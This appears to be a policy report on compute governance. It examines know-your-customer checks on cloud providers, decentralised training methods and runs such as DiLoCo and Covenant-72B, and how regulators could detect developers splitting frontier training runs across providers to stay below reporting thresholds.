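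Colossus 2 is so big that even seven per cent of it is a lot of computing power. If Colossus 2 had the 1.1 million H100-equivalents expected for July, Horinger has about 77,000. If the Ascend chips also reached 40% of their peak speed, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 38 days and one of Grok 4's size in a little over six months. China is far behind in total capacity, but a single frontier run does not need a country's total capacity, and no American provider would be in a position to notice this one.

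Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad, and Epoch AI's figures for China leave these chips out. Seferis and Fist accept that governments in the US, the EU and China would have to coordinate, and call this the main challenge for reporting between providers. Until those governments coordinate, the assumption of a few known providers holds for only part of the world market, though it is the largest part.

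### The case for providers, and Mueller's objection

Asking providers still has practical advantages. OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, with some now from SpaceX. A regulator could learn about nearly all the compute of these two leading developers from six American companies. No other outside group that small has comparable records. Ansari rates the use of billing records as deployable today, but notes that one provider's records don't show what the same customer did elsewhere.

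Providers now build whole sites for a single customer, which makes it harder to cut a customer off than it was when Heim and Egan counted that power in providers' favour. If Oracle cut off OpenAI at Abilene, it would leave one of the world's largest data centres empty. A provider in that position will probably not act on suspicion alone, so the power to stop a run is credible only if the government can order the provider to use it.

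Mueller (2024), of the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in *Rethinking AI Governance* that what people call AI is an outgrowth of ordinary computing, a single global system of devices, networks, data and software, and not a separate thing to control. AI applications are so numerous, and so hard to distinguish from other computing, that anyone who tries to govern AI ends up having to govern chips, cloud companies, the internet, data and software as well. In his words, "'AI governance' is just digital governance." He expects attempts to govern AI either to prove unworkable or to concentrate power in ways that could backfire on the people who propose them.

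This defeats KYC for compute only if regulators can't separate frontier training from other computing. They can separate it by size, because a frontier cluster is large enough to detect from outside. A scheme that applies to a dozen customers can therefore use a size threshold and doesn't have to define AI in general.

Mueller's objection is stronger when applied to the computing done inside a data centre. According to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. Companies such as Meta now use large models with the same basic design as a chatbot in their recommendation systems, and the November rule's exemption for recommender systems depends on telling the two apart. The lower a rule sets its threshold, the more ordinary computing it covers and the stronger Mueller's objection becomes.

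His warning about concentrated power also fits the ownership figures. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips to other AI developers while building models of their own. Under a KYC scheme they would question competitors about their plans and decide when to report them. Regulators could limit abuse, for example by keeping a provider's compliance staff apart from its AI laboratory, but the conflict of interest would remain as long as providers did the checking. Providers are convenient to regulate because a few companies own so much of the computing power, so a scheme that depends on them gives the government a reason to want ownership to stay concentrated.

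Mueller also argues that no single state has authority over the whole system, and the sites in Inner Mongolia, Malaysia and the Emirates support this. He thinks this limits how much governance is feasible. A national scheme could still be useful, because the main suppliers of the two largest developers that rent their chips are all American companies, and the US government could require them to check their customers without any other country's agreement.

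## How scattered machines train one model, and how large such runs have become

A frontier developer who could pool thousands of small machines over the internet would not need Amazon, Microsoft or any other large cloud provider. Several groups have trained models on pooled machines since 2024, but the largest such run used about a thousandth as much compute as Grok 4. Whether the gap closes depends on how much these projects can cut the data their machines exchange and how many machines they can attract.

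### Why training normally needs one site

To train one model on many chips, developers usually give each machine its own copy of the model and a different share of the data. At every step, each machine calculates a gradient, a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows how to change the parameters to reduce the model's errors. The machines average their gradients and all make the same change. Without the averaging, the copies would become different models.

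These lists are enormous. A model with 72 billion parameters has a gradient of 72 billion numbers, and at 16 bits (two bytes) per number, that is 144 GB. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put the links between machines in a data centre at tens of gigabytes per second, so the exchange takes a few seconds there. Over an internet connection of 100 megabits per second (Mbps), the upload alone takes

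144 × 10^9 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10^8 bits per second ≈ 11,500 seconds

or 3.2 hours, and the machines would have to repeat it after every step. A large run has many thousands of steps. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works this out for DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion parameters. At 60 Mbps, a typical upload speed for a household, training it would take 5,000 years.

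### DiLoCo, step by step

The method behind most of the recent runs comes from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo* (short for "distributed low-communication"), let the copies drift apart for a while and then bring them back together. The participants, called workers, can be single machines or whole clusters:

1. Every worker starts with the same shared model.
2. Each worker trains its own copy on its own share of the data for H steps, without contacting the others.
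3. Each worker subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, and the workers average these differences.
4. An "outer" update applies the average to the shared model, and the cycle begins again.

Steps 3 and 4 are, in symbols,

Δ = (1/k) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₖ)]

θ′ = OuterOpt(θ, Δ)

Here k is the number of workers, θ is the list of shared parameters at the start of the round, and θ₁ to θₖ are the workers' versions after H steps. Δ is their average difference from θ and is used as a gradient. OuterOpt is the rule that uses Δ to update θ, and θ′ is the new shared model. The simplest rule subtracts Δ from θ. If a parameter starts at 5.0 and three workers move it to 4.6, 4.8 and 4.4, the differences are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, so Δ is 0.4 and the new value is 4.6, the average of the workers' values. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, which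 also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds. This moves the model further in directions that recur from round to round.

The workers now communicate once every H steps instead of at every step. In DiLoCo's main experiment, eight workers trained a model of 150 million parameters with H = 500. It reached a perplexity of 15.02 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Ordinary training on the same amount of data, with an exchange at every step, reached 15.30, so DiLoCo did slightly better with a 500th of the communication. Ordinary training with eight times as many updates did better still, at 14.72, but took eight times as long.

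A larger H reduces communication but gives the copies more time to drift apart. Going from H = 50 to H = 1,000 cut the traffic 20-fold and raised perplexity by 2.9%. Adding workers also reduces performance. Epoch AI concludes from figures in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that dividing a run among eight workers loses as much performance as cutting its compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 workers would need about six times the compute of a centralised one, but nobody has tested DiLoCo with anything close to that many.

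### Sending less at each exchange

DiLoCo alone would not make training a 72-billion-parameter model practical on a 100 Mbps connection. In Covenant-72B, the largest run so far, each step took about 40 seconds. At that speed, 500 steps would take five and a half hours, and a 3.2-hour upload afterwards would leave the chips idle for more than a third of the total time.

Developers therefore compress each exchange too. They can use fewer bits for each number (quantisation) or send only the largest changes (sparsification). In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) combined both with DiLoCo in a method called SparseLoCo. Each worker divides its changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each block. Each number sent takes 2 bits, and its position in the block takes another 12. A block therefore shrinks from 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits to 64 × 14 = 896 bits,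 a 146-fold reduction.

Lidin and colleagues give the same ratio, "more than 146×", compared with sending every number. They must be starting from 32 bits per number, because the reduction from the 16-bit figure of 144 GB is only 73-fold.

| What a worker sends for 72 billion parameters | Size | Upload time at 100 Mbps |
|---|---|---|
| All changes at 32 bits | 288 GB | 6.4 hours |
| All changes at 16 bits | 144 GB | 3.2 hours |
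| SparseLoCo | 2 GB | 2.6 minutes |

In a technique called error feedback, each worker stores the changes it leaves out and adds 95% of them to its changes in the next round, so a small change that keeps pointing the same way eventually becomes large enough to send. With compression and H = 30, each Covenant-72B worker uploaded less than 1/4,000 as much data as it would have if it had sent everything at 32 bits after every step.

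Uploading is the easier half, however, because each worker also has to download the changes of all the others. With 20 workers that is about 37 GB, which would take 50 minutes at 100 Mbps, compared with 20 minutes of training per round. Lidin and colleagues report an average of 70 seconds for the whole exchange on connections limited to 500 Mbps down and 110 Mbps up, but at those speeds the downloads alone should have taken ten minutes. The figures would roughly agree if the limits were in megabytes per second, which would make the connections eight times faster. Either way, an ordinary home connection would have been too slow for this run.

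### Exchanging data while the chips keep working

Workers can also keep training while they exchange parameters. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a method in which workers divide the parameters into fragments and exchange them at different points in the cycle, which spreads out the traffic. They merge the result of each exchange a few steps late, because training continues while a fragment is in transit. Epoch AI estimates that the method, with 4-bit numbers, needs a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training.

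The delay has to stay short, because the merged result is already out of date when it arrives. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that used the overlap without the fragments. With a delay of five steps, the longest the inventors recommend, training broke down after about 900 steps. It broke down after about 500 with the inventors' own settings. Fragments therefore seem essential to the method. The same experiments suggest that overlapping gains very little on slow connections. Five of Covenant-72B's steps last a little over three minutes, which is enough time for a 2 GB upload at 100 Mbps but not for 50 minutes of downloads.

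### Splitting a model that is too big for one machine

In DiLoCo, every worker needs enough memory for the whole model. The weights alone of a 72-billion-parameter model take up 144 GB, while a good gaming card has 24 GB. Owners of such cards can take part only if each card holds a piece of the model.

The start-up Pluralis Research built its Agora system for this purpose. It divided a model of 8.6 billion parameters into seven consecutive stages, each a group of layers, and gave every worker a copy of one stage. Text enters at the first stage, each stage passes its output to the next, and corrections then travel back through the stages. Separate coordinating programs, called trainers, choose a worker at each stage, give more work to the faster ones and skip any that fail.

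The traffic here is mostly the stages' outputs. For a passage of 4,096 tokens, one output is 671 megabits, which takes over three seconds to send at 200 Mbps. Pluralis designed the model so that its stages produce only outputs of a restricted form, which they can compress a hundredfold without loss. Workers at the same stage also have to keep their copies in sync, so every 20 steps they average 5% of their parameters in the background, covering each parameter once every 400 steps.

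Splitting a model across machines becomes easier as the model grows. If a developer doubles the width of every layer, each stage sends twice as much data but does four times as much calculation, so communication takes up a smaller share of the time. But Avraham and colleagues point out that bigger models may also need more stages, and each additional stage lengthens the route the data travels.

In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) go further by training each block of a model separately, with its own objective, before joining the blocks. A test with six workers on a single eight-chip machine reached a loss of 1.385, compared with about 1.32 for ordinary training. The result is promising for a small experiment, but it is little evidence of how the method would perform on large models.

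Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better, because most of the work is running the model rather than updating it. Contributors can attempt tasks using a copy of the model that is a few steps old, then send back the text. Prime Intellect did this for *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which improved an existing 32-billion-parameter model. More than 800 machines contributed, according to Epoch AI, and together they used four times as much compute as the machines that updated the weights. Prime Intellect went back to centralised training for the larger INTELLECT-3.

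### Admitting, checking and paying contributors

The organisers of early runs mostly worked with people they had approved. An open network has to accept strangers. Some will have slow or faulty machines, and some may cheat to collect a reward or try to sabotage the model.

Covenant AI, the organiser of Covenant-72B, let anyone with suitable hardware take part through Bittensor, a blockchain that pays contributors in tokens. A program called Gauntlet assigned each contributor a share of the data and decided whose work counted. After every round, a validator (a participant that grades the others' work) measured how much a contributor's changes improved the model on small samples of their assigned data and of unassigned data. Honest training should help more on the assigned data, so a contributor whose changes helped more on the unassigned data got a negative score as a probable copier. The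 validator tested only some contributors at a time, because testing everyone in every round would have been too slow, and kept a running ranking.

Each round's average included changes from the best-ranked contributors, up to a maximum of 20. Gauntlet also scaled each contribution to a typical size so that no single one could dominate. On average, 24.4 contributors submitted work in a round and Gauntlet used the work of 16.9, so nearly a third of the submissions went unused. Some of this surplus was intentional, so that the network could replace anyone who dropped out.

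Pluralis checked machines mainly when they joined. A central service, the Authorizer, required at least 24 GB of graphics memory, 80 GB of ordinary memory and a 200 Mbps connection, and verified that the contributor was running unmodified software. It then assigned the machine to a stage and issued a short-lived digital credential. Pluralis could expel a contributor simply by not renewing it. The run took only about 60 machines at a time, so contributors competed for places. Over the whole run, 612 distinct clients, counted by internet address, asked to join, and 208 got in.

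Pluralis hopes to pay contributors with a stake in the model. If nobody can copy the complete weights, anyone who wants to use the model has to use the network that trained it, and the contributors can share the income. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a way to prevent contributors from assembling the weights. The Pluralis run didn't fully put this into practice. No outside contributor held the whole model, but Pluralis had machines at every stage and regularly saved a copy of each stage, so it could assemble the model itself.

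Tokens add another problem, because their price can fall while the cost of hardware doesn't. *Covenant AI’s TGIF Recap*, published by the Bittensor news site TAO Daily, reports that the Covenant run exposed a serious problem with incentives linked to token prices and hardware.

Both runs had an organiser and relied on central services. Covenant-72B's contributors exchanged their changes through Cloudflare's storage service. In the Pluralis run, only Pluralis's own machines did the averaging and ran the first and last stages. Avraham and colleagues write that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

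### The runs so far

Volunteers had trained small models together for years before the first runs with billions of parameters. The table shows the main pretraining runs since then. The FLOP figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B come from the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Contributors and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
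| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 | Approved contributors, up to 14 machines at once with eight H100s each |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10^23 | Approved contributors |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 | Open to all, at least 70 contributors, up to 20 at once with eight or more B200s each |
| Pluralis-8B (June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1×10^22 | Open to all, 330 machines, about 60 at once, mostly with consumer graphics cards |

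The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) describes Prime Intellect's run, which used only DiLoCo with H = 100 and 8-bit numbers. The run's chips were busy 82% of the time, compared with 94.5% for Covenant-72B, even though that later model was seven times larger. Epoch AI puts INTELLECT-1's general ability at about the level of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small Chinese model from the same period that took a similar amount of compute to train.

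Large decentralised runs have not always produced good models. Lidin and colleagues tested several models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Consilience scored 24.2%, about what guessing would achieve, and INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%. Nous Research, the company behind Consilience, presented its run as proof that decentralised training works at that scale, and in *The Next Phase of Psyche* it announced a move "from provability to performance".

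Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, slightly above Meta's Llama 2 70B (65.6%) and the openly developed K2 (65.5%), both trained on ordinary clusters. Llama 2 was trained on nearly twice as much data as Covenant-72B. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored below both. After fine-tuning for conversation, it solved 64% of the school mathematics problems in another test, compared with 79% for K2.

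This is good evidence that training over the internet can produce a normal, working model. It doesn't show that the method does not reduce quality, because Covenant-72B had newer training data than Llama 2, which dates from 2023, and Lidin and colleagues accept that the comparison was not controlled. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of an AI research newsletter, describes the result as a model people would have enjoyed in 2023 or 2024 but might find "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

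Pluralis-8B offers a cleaner comparison, with a second training run on a conventional cluster using the same data. The conventionally trained model learned only slightly better, even though contributors joined the decentralised run 669 times and left 607 times. When many left at once around step 40,000, the decentralised model recovered without intervention. Both runs used the same compressed design, so the comparison measures the effect of unreliable machines but not the effect of compression. The comparison also covered less than half of the training. Per unit of computing capacity, the decentralised run processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s would on a similar model.

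Covenant-72B still appears to be the largest completed run as of November 2026. The network it ran on has since changed hands, after what BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) calls a governance crisis. Its new developer promised a trillion-parameter model, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live*, and replaced pooled training with a contest in which whoever submits the best model collects all the rewards until someone beats it. The contest has produced a 10-billion-parameter model, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. Victor's *Bittensor This Week* reports that a developer in another part of Bittensor demonstrated training of a 176-billion-parameter model on four machines linked by the internet. This shows that a model of that size can run on such a network, but the demonstration was far from a complete training run.

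### Home computers or data-centre servers

Larger decentralised training runs such as INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B used chips made for data centres, in servers of eight. Someone with a gaming computer could not have joined them, although people often picture decentralised training as thousands of gamers lending their graphics cards. At full strength Covenant-72B had at least 160 B200s, about as fast as 360 H100s.

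Pluralis came much closer to the popular picture, because it excluded the most powerful data-centre chips to prove it could do without them. Of the 330 machines, 55% had gaming cards, the RTX 4090 or 5090. Most of the others had professional workstation cards, but 22% had the L40S, a data-centre card, which by late June was the most common card in the run.

Even the gaming cards may not have been in people's homes. The contributors' machines had a median of 504 GB of ordinary memory, many times what a home computer has, and a median download speed of 703 Mbps. Both figures are typical of servers. Companies do rent out servers with gaming cards, and Avraham and colleagues mention an outage at a compute provider as one possible reason so many machines left together. A fair number of contributors therefore probably rented their machines, though the evidence is indirect and doesn't show what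 proportion did.

Renting is plausible for Covenant-72B too. Few individuals own a server with eight B200s, and a contributor who wanted to earn tokens for a few weeks would have had little reason to buy one. But the hardware alone doesn't show whether a contributor rented from a cloud company or owned the machine.

The contributors to Pluralis-8B also supplied less of the computing power than one would expect from their number. The machines had a combined peak speed equal to that of about 40 H100s. Pluralis's 24 machines in the first and last stages accounted for 30% of that. If its 20 machines in the middle stages were equally fast, Pluralis provided more than half of the total.

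### How far the largest run is from the frontier

Covenant-72B would have needed about 21 times as much training compute to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, about 210 times as much to reach California's 10^26, and roughly 1,000 times as much to match Grok 4.

We can estimate what closing that gap would take from the run's published settings. In each round of about 21 minutes, an average of 16.9 contributors processed nearly 200 million tokens, which works out at about 7×10^16 FLOP/s for the whole network. The table is optimistic because it assumes that the network never pauses and that extra contributors don't reduce its efficiency.

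| Size of the training run | Time at Covenant-72B's average speed | Eight-chip B200 servers needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 4.7 years | 290 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 47 years | 2,900 |
| 5×10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 230 years | 14,000 |

A single medium-sized cloud company could supply a network of 290 servers. Gathering 14,000 servers, or some 115,000 chips, from independent contributors would be much harder, and enthusiasm alone would not come close to achieving it. If Pluralis had admitted all 612 clients that applied, and their machines had been like those of its other contributors, they would have added only the peak speed of about 200 H100s.

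Decentralised projects are also well behind open projects that use a normal cluster. In September 2026 the Marin project began training a model on chips donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the model uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token and was due to train on 18 trillion tokens by 1 December. That would take about 2.5×10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B. A group without billions of dollars that wants to train a large open model may do better to find one generous donor than many small contributors.

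### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI reviewed the field in December 2025 and concluded that bandwidth will probably not be the limiting factor. INTELLECT-1 used only the two simplest techniques. Epoch AI estimates that stronger compression would allow a model eight times larger to be trained over the same connections. That would take about 64 times the compute, because larger models also need more data. Exchanging data in the background could add another factor of four. Epoch AI warns that many of these methods are untested in combination or at scale.

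The compute used in the largest decentralised training runs has grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year for frontier runs. If both trends continue, decentralised training would catch up with the frontier around 2031.

Epoch AI doubts that they will both continue, because the networks would need too many chips. It looks at two older projects to judge how many they might attract:

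- Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4×10^18 FLOP/s. A network of that speed could do about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days, enough for a model on the scale of GPT-4.
- The Bitcoin network, whose members earn money for their computing, runs on about $30 billion worth of equipment. The same sum would pay for an AI data centre of about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3×10^27 FLOP.

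Epoch AI infers that today's decentralised networks might grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold, and that their rapid growth could last another three to six years. It still thinks they are unlikely to gather as much compute as a frontier training run needs this decade.

The two cases are so far apart that the forecast depends almost entirely on whether contributors can make money. Folding@home relied on volunteers, and its limit is only about 40 times the training compute of Covenant-72B. Bitcoin's limit is six times the training compute of Grok 4, but Bitcoin took years to get there and pays its members in a currency they can sell at once. A decentralised AI project has to persuade people that its tokens, or a share in its model, will be worth something. If the largest training runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, they reached 3×10^27 FLOP around the autumn of 2026, so even a network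 as well funded as Bitcoin's would now only match them.

Growth since the end of 2024 has also been slower than the long-term trend. Covenant-72B came about 15 months after INTELLECT-1 and used eight times as much compute. That is growth of roughly fivefold a year, no faster than at the frontier. At the long-term rate of 20-fold a year, the increase would have been more than 40-fold. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, and one well-funded project could restore the old pace, but the record seems not to have risen between March and November 2026.

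One of Epoch AI's figures probably understates the gap between the Covenant network and a frontier data centre. Epoch puts the network's speed at 9×10^17 FLOP/s, about 300 times slower than the data centre. That speed is more than ten times what the run's own settings imply, and more than twice the peak 16-bit speed of 160 B200s. At the speed the settings imply, the network is over 4,000 times slower than the data centre.

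Epoch AI still expects decentralised networks to matter, because chips and algorithms keep improving and the networks may produce strong open models some distance behind the frontier. A decentralised run could therefore produce a model powerful enough to worry a regulator, even if it never matched the largest companies' models.

### The same methods inside a large company

Google's researchers have also continued to develop DiLoCo to help large runs cope with failures. A run on one synchronised cluster stops whenever an important part fails, and failures become more frequent as chips are added. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours.

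*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, divides the chips into groups called learners, each of which trains its own copy of the model without waiting for the others. A central program, the syncer, works through the model one fragment at a time. When enough learners are ready, it collects their versions of the fragment, merges them and sends the result back. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more tokens since the last merge. If a learner fails, the others continue, and the failed learner gets the latest fragments when it returns.

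The team simulated failures to estimate what share of the chips' time would go into useful work. With 150,000 chips, close to the size of today's frontier runs, the share was 88% for a single synchronised group and 99% for 16 learners. With 2.4 million chips, it was 40% for the single group and 86% for the learners. In real experiments, which used only about a thousand chips, the models performed about as well as those from ordinary training.

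The paper shows that a company with some of the world's largest data centres has a practical reason to make its chips less reliant on constant contact, though it doesn't establish that Google trains its Gemini models this way. Epoch AI expects such companies to use these methods to survive failures and get more out of older hardware. It expects them to avoid the public internet, because they can afford something more efficient. A company that no longer needs all its chips in constant contact also has less need to keep them in one building, or to rent them all from one provider.

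## Splitting one training run among several providers

A company can split a training run without volunteers by renting a large cluster from each of three ordinary cloud companies and staying below the compute threshold at every one. Each provider knows its customer and can see that the job is big, but none can tell from its own records that the whole run is over the threshold. Egan and Heim foresaw this in 2023 and called it "compute structuring", borrowing the term "structuring" from banking.

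### How banks deal with structuring

FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005) describes two basic forms of structuring. In one, a customer deposits $9,900 in cash, for example, on several different days. In the other, one or more customers make multiple transactions at one or more branches, over one or more days. In both, they want to keep the bank from reporting a cash transaction above $10,000. Splitting transactions for this purpose is illegal even if the money did not come from a crime.

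According to the FFIEC's *Currency Transaction Reporting*, a bank must treat all the cash a person pays in on one business day, at any of its US branches, as a single transaction if it knows that the deposits come from or on behalf of the same person. A customer who splits $12,000 between two branches on one afternoon therefore doesn't avoid a currency transaction report. The bank doesn't have to add up deposits from different days for this report, so it must also watch for patterns and report suspected structuring separately. If a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 again on Wednesday, the FFIEC's *Appendix G* says the bank should not assume from the pattern alone that this is structuring, but may need to look into the account's history and what else it knows about the customer.

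The legal definition also covers transactions "at one or more financial institutions". Someone who deposits $9,900 at each of three banks to avoid the report breaks the law, even though each bank sees only one ordinary deposit. FinCEN can compare the reports that banks send it, but it receives none if no bank finds the deposit odd enough to report. A compute scheme modelled on banking would have the same weakness.

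The $10,000 limit dates from 1970. Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, reports that members of Congress want the Treasury to raise it. A compute threshold would need to be revised far more often than once every 50 years.

### One after another, or side by side

Compute providers have one advantage over banks because their running total for each customer doesn't reset daily, so a customer gains nothing by spreading its orders over time at one provider. Heim and colleagues also think a provider can fairly easily detect a run spread over its own data centres, because it can see all of the machines and all of the customer's records. The November 2026 export rule counts "linked data centers" together. It is harder to detect a run when the customer splits it among several providers, or among several accounts that nobody has connected.

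Seferis and Fist distinguish two ways of splitting a training run among providers. A developer can divide the run into stages, training the model at one provider and then continuing from the partly trained weights at the next. They regard this as the most straightforward and affordable way, since it changes the logistics but hardly changes the training itself. Alternatively, the developer can use all the providers at once and train a copy of the model at each, as in DiLoCo.

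Only training on several providers at the same time depends on low-communication methods. A developer could move a partly trained model from one provider to the next even if research on those methods had failed.

Splitting a run doesn't change the developer's own legal duties, because under California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act these depend on the compute used to train the model, wherever the chips were. A developer that splits a run and doesn't report it is therefore already breaking those laws. But it avoids the independent check by the provider, which is the main reason for having a KYC scheme.

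### An example with three providers

Larkfield, the invented Delaware company, first asked its provider for 20,000 H100s for 60 days, or about 4×10^25 FLOP. Suppose it places the same order with three providers to train one model. The threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and the run comes to

3 × 4×10^25 = 1.2×10^26 FLOP

| | One part after another | Parts side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the run | 180 days | 60 days |
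| What each provider sees | 4×10^25 FLOP, 40% of the threshold | The same |
| Reports, if providers report only customers above 10^26 | None | None |
| Reports, if providers report every job above 10^24 | Three, with consecutive dates | Three, with the same dates and a record of traffic between the sites |
| When the combined total passes 10^26 | About day 150 | About day 50 |

Under Egan and Heim's original scheme, the providers would not have started the full check, because the first warning comes at 50% of the threshold and Larkfield never exceeds 40% at any of them.

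With the lower reporting level, an official who combines the three reports finds one customer with 1.2×10^26 FLOP. That is a good reason to ask questions, but it doesn't establish that Larkfield trained a model above the threshold. It might have trained three smaller models, or used some of the chips for its translation service. The estimate is also too rough to show that the total exceeded the threshold. If the chips ran at 30% of peak speed instead of 40%, the total would be 9×10^25, which is below it.

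Using several providers is also not suspicious in itself. OpenAI and Anthropic each rent from several because no single company can easily supply all the computing power they need. A law against compute structuring, like the one against structuring bank transactions, would therefore have to depend on the developer's purpose, which prosecutors would have to prove.

### How Seferis and Fist would detect it

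Seferis and Fist have worked out a procedure for combining the records, which they call Algorithm 2. It builds on their three-way test for whether a job could be training:

1. Take one customer's ID and a list of its jobs.
2. For every period between the start of the first job and the end of the last, collect the jobs that could be training.
3. Form every possible group of jobs that follow one another. Add up each group's compute, and divide the sum by the time the group took.
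4. Do the same for jobs that run at the same time, but only if they exchange more than a set amount of data with each other.
5. Do it again for groups that mix both kinds.
6. Mark the customer "to-be-inspected" if any group is over the limit for total compute or the limit for speed. Otherwise mark it "benign".

For a group whose jobs used C₁, C₂ and so on over a combined time t, the customer needs inspecting if

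C₁ + C₂ + … ≥ C or (C₁ + C₂ + …) / t ≥ R

C is the legal threshold, here 10^26 operations. R is the speed threshold from the three-way test, about 10^18 operations per second for a run of that size. D is the limit on data exchange. Seferis and Fist calculate it by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the number of updates it would need, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude to be safe.

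Each of Larkfield's orders runs at 8×10^18 operations per second, eight times R, so the procedure would mark Larkfield for inspection because of the first order alone, before anyone had added up the operations. Heim and colleagues recommend measuring speed as well as the total for this reason. At this speed, Larkfield would pass 10^26 operations in under five months if it stayed with the first provider, so the provider can see that the job could reach that total even though Larkfield plans to leave after 60 days.

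The speed limit is powerful but crude, because it applies to anyone who uses more than about 2,500 H100s for work that could be training, even a company that only runs a busy chatbot. Adding jobs together is most useful when each one is below the speed limit and would not attract attention on its own.

The procedure counts simultaneous jobs together only if data passes between them, but it counts consecutive jobs together regardless. An honest company that trains three unrelated models in a row may therefore be marked for inspection when the third takes its total past 10^26. A regulator could reduce these false alarms by checking whether the later job started from the earlier job's weights, though it would need the customer's help.

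Seferis and Fist define the list of jobs as those that are running or booked. Including booked jobs is a good idea because a regulator could act when Larkfield places its third order, rather than months later. But finished jobs would drop off the list, and so would the first part of a run done in stages. The register has to keep finished jobs too, perhaps for the 18 months that Seferis and Fist regard as the longest a developer would spend on a frontier model.

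### Finding the common customer

The procedure requires every company with a suitable cluster to take part, which is why Seferis and Fist assume that there are fewer than ten. The companies must also share their reports and classify jobs correctly. Rahman and Tajdari warn that the defence against structuring "collapses" if customers can pass training off as something else.

The procedure's main weakness is that it adds up jobs by customer ID, so it can't detect when three IDs belong to the same customer. To protect privacy, Seferis and Fist would let providers report an identifier in place of the customer's legal name. This only works if every provider uses the same identifier for Larkfield. If each provider sends its own account number, the register will list three customers with 4×10^25 FLOP each. A tax number would solve the problem for a single company, but not for three companies with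 the same owner.

FinCEN tells banks to presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if one person owns them all. A bank adds their cash transactions together only if it finds that they don't operate separately, for example because they have the same staff and address, or because one firm repeatedly pays another's expenses. The presumption makes sense for a family with a restaurant and a laundry, but it seems too generous for three companies with the same owner that each rent 20,000 H100s. Since there are so few customers of that size, a regulator could add up all the computing power rented under common ownership and let the owner explain why the projects are separate.

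To do so, it has to know who the owners are. When Egan and Heim wrote, a new US rule was about to require companies to report their owners to FinCEN, and they hoped it would make shell companies less of a problem. That help is now mostly gone. The U.S. Treasury announced in August, in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), that American companies no longer have to report and that FinCEN will delete the information it holds on American owners. Foreign companies registered in the US must still report their foreign owners. The Treasury described the old requirement as a burden on millions of law-abiding businesses. Singh (2026), in *Trump administration sued over rollback of corporate ownership reporting rules*, reports that 21 states and the District of Columbia asked a court in October to overturn the change.

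Unless they succeed, a provider can still ask Larkfield who owns it, but the Commerce Department will have no federal register of American owners to check the answer against. Requiring only companies that rent very large clusters to report their owners would restore the most useful part of the register without burdening small businesses.

The check on owners would also have to apply at a much lower level of computing use than Egan and Heim proposed. They reserve it for customers near the threshold, but each part of a divided run is deliberately kept well below it. At the lower level of 10^24 operations, the check would apply to anyone who rents 1,000 H100s for about a month, which costs about $3.5 million at the price in Heim and Egan's 2023 example. Many more companies can afford that than a $350 million training run. Some of the industry's complaints about cost and privacy are therefore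 harder to dismiss than they would be if the check covered only a dozen frontier developers.

### Whether parts that run side by side can be found

Seferis and Fist claim that their procedure works against parallel splitting unless the parts can train almost independently. A training run doesn't normally exchange data with the outside world, so they would be suspicious of any job that looks like training but does. Heim and colleagues point out that providers already meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, and sometimes charge for it. The amount and timing of this traffic can indicate whether machines elsewhere took part in the job.

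How well this works depends on D, the limit on data exchange, and newer training methods have made D harder to set. Covenant-72B gives an idea of the scale. The run took around 5,500 rounds of 30 steps, or 165,000 steps. With an ordinary exchange after every step, each participant would have uploaded

144 GB × 165,000 ≈ 24,000 terabytes

With the methods the organisers actually used, it was 2 GB per round, or about 11 terabytes. If a regulator set D a thousand times below the ordinary figure, at 24 terabytes, two such participants would stay just under it even counting both directions. The regulator could choose a lower D, as the phrase "few orders of magnitude" allows. But a trillion tokens of text take up several terabytes, so a much lower limit would also catch companies that merely copy a dataset from one provider to another.

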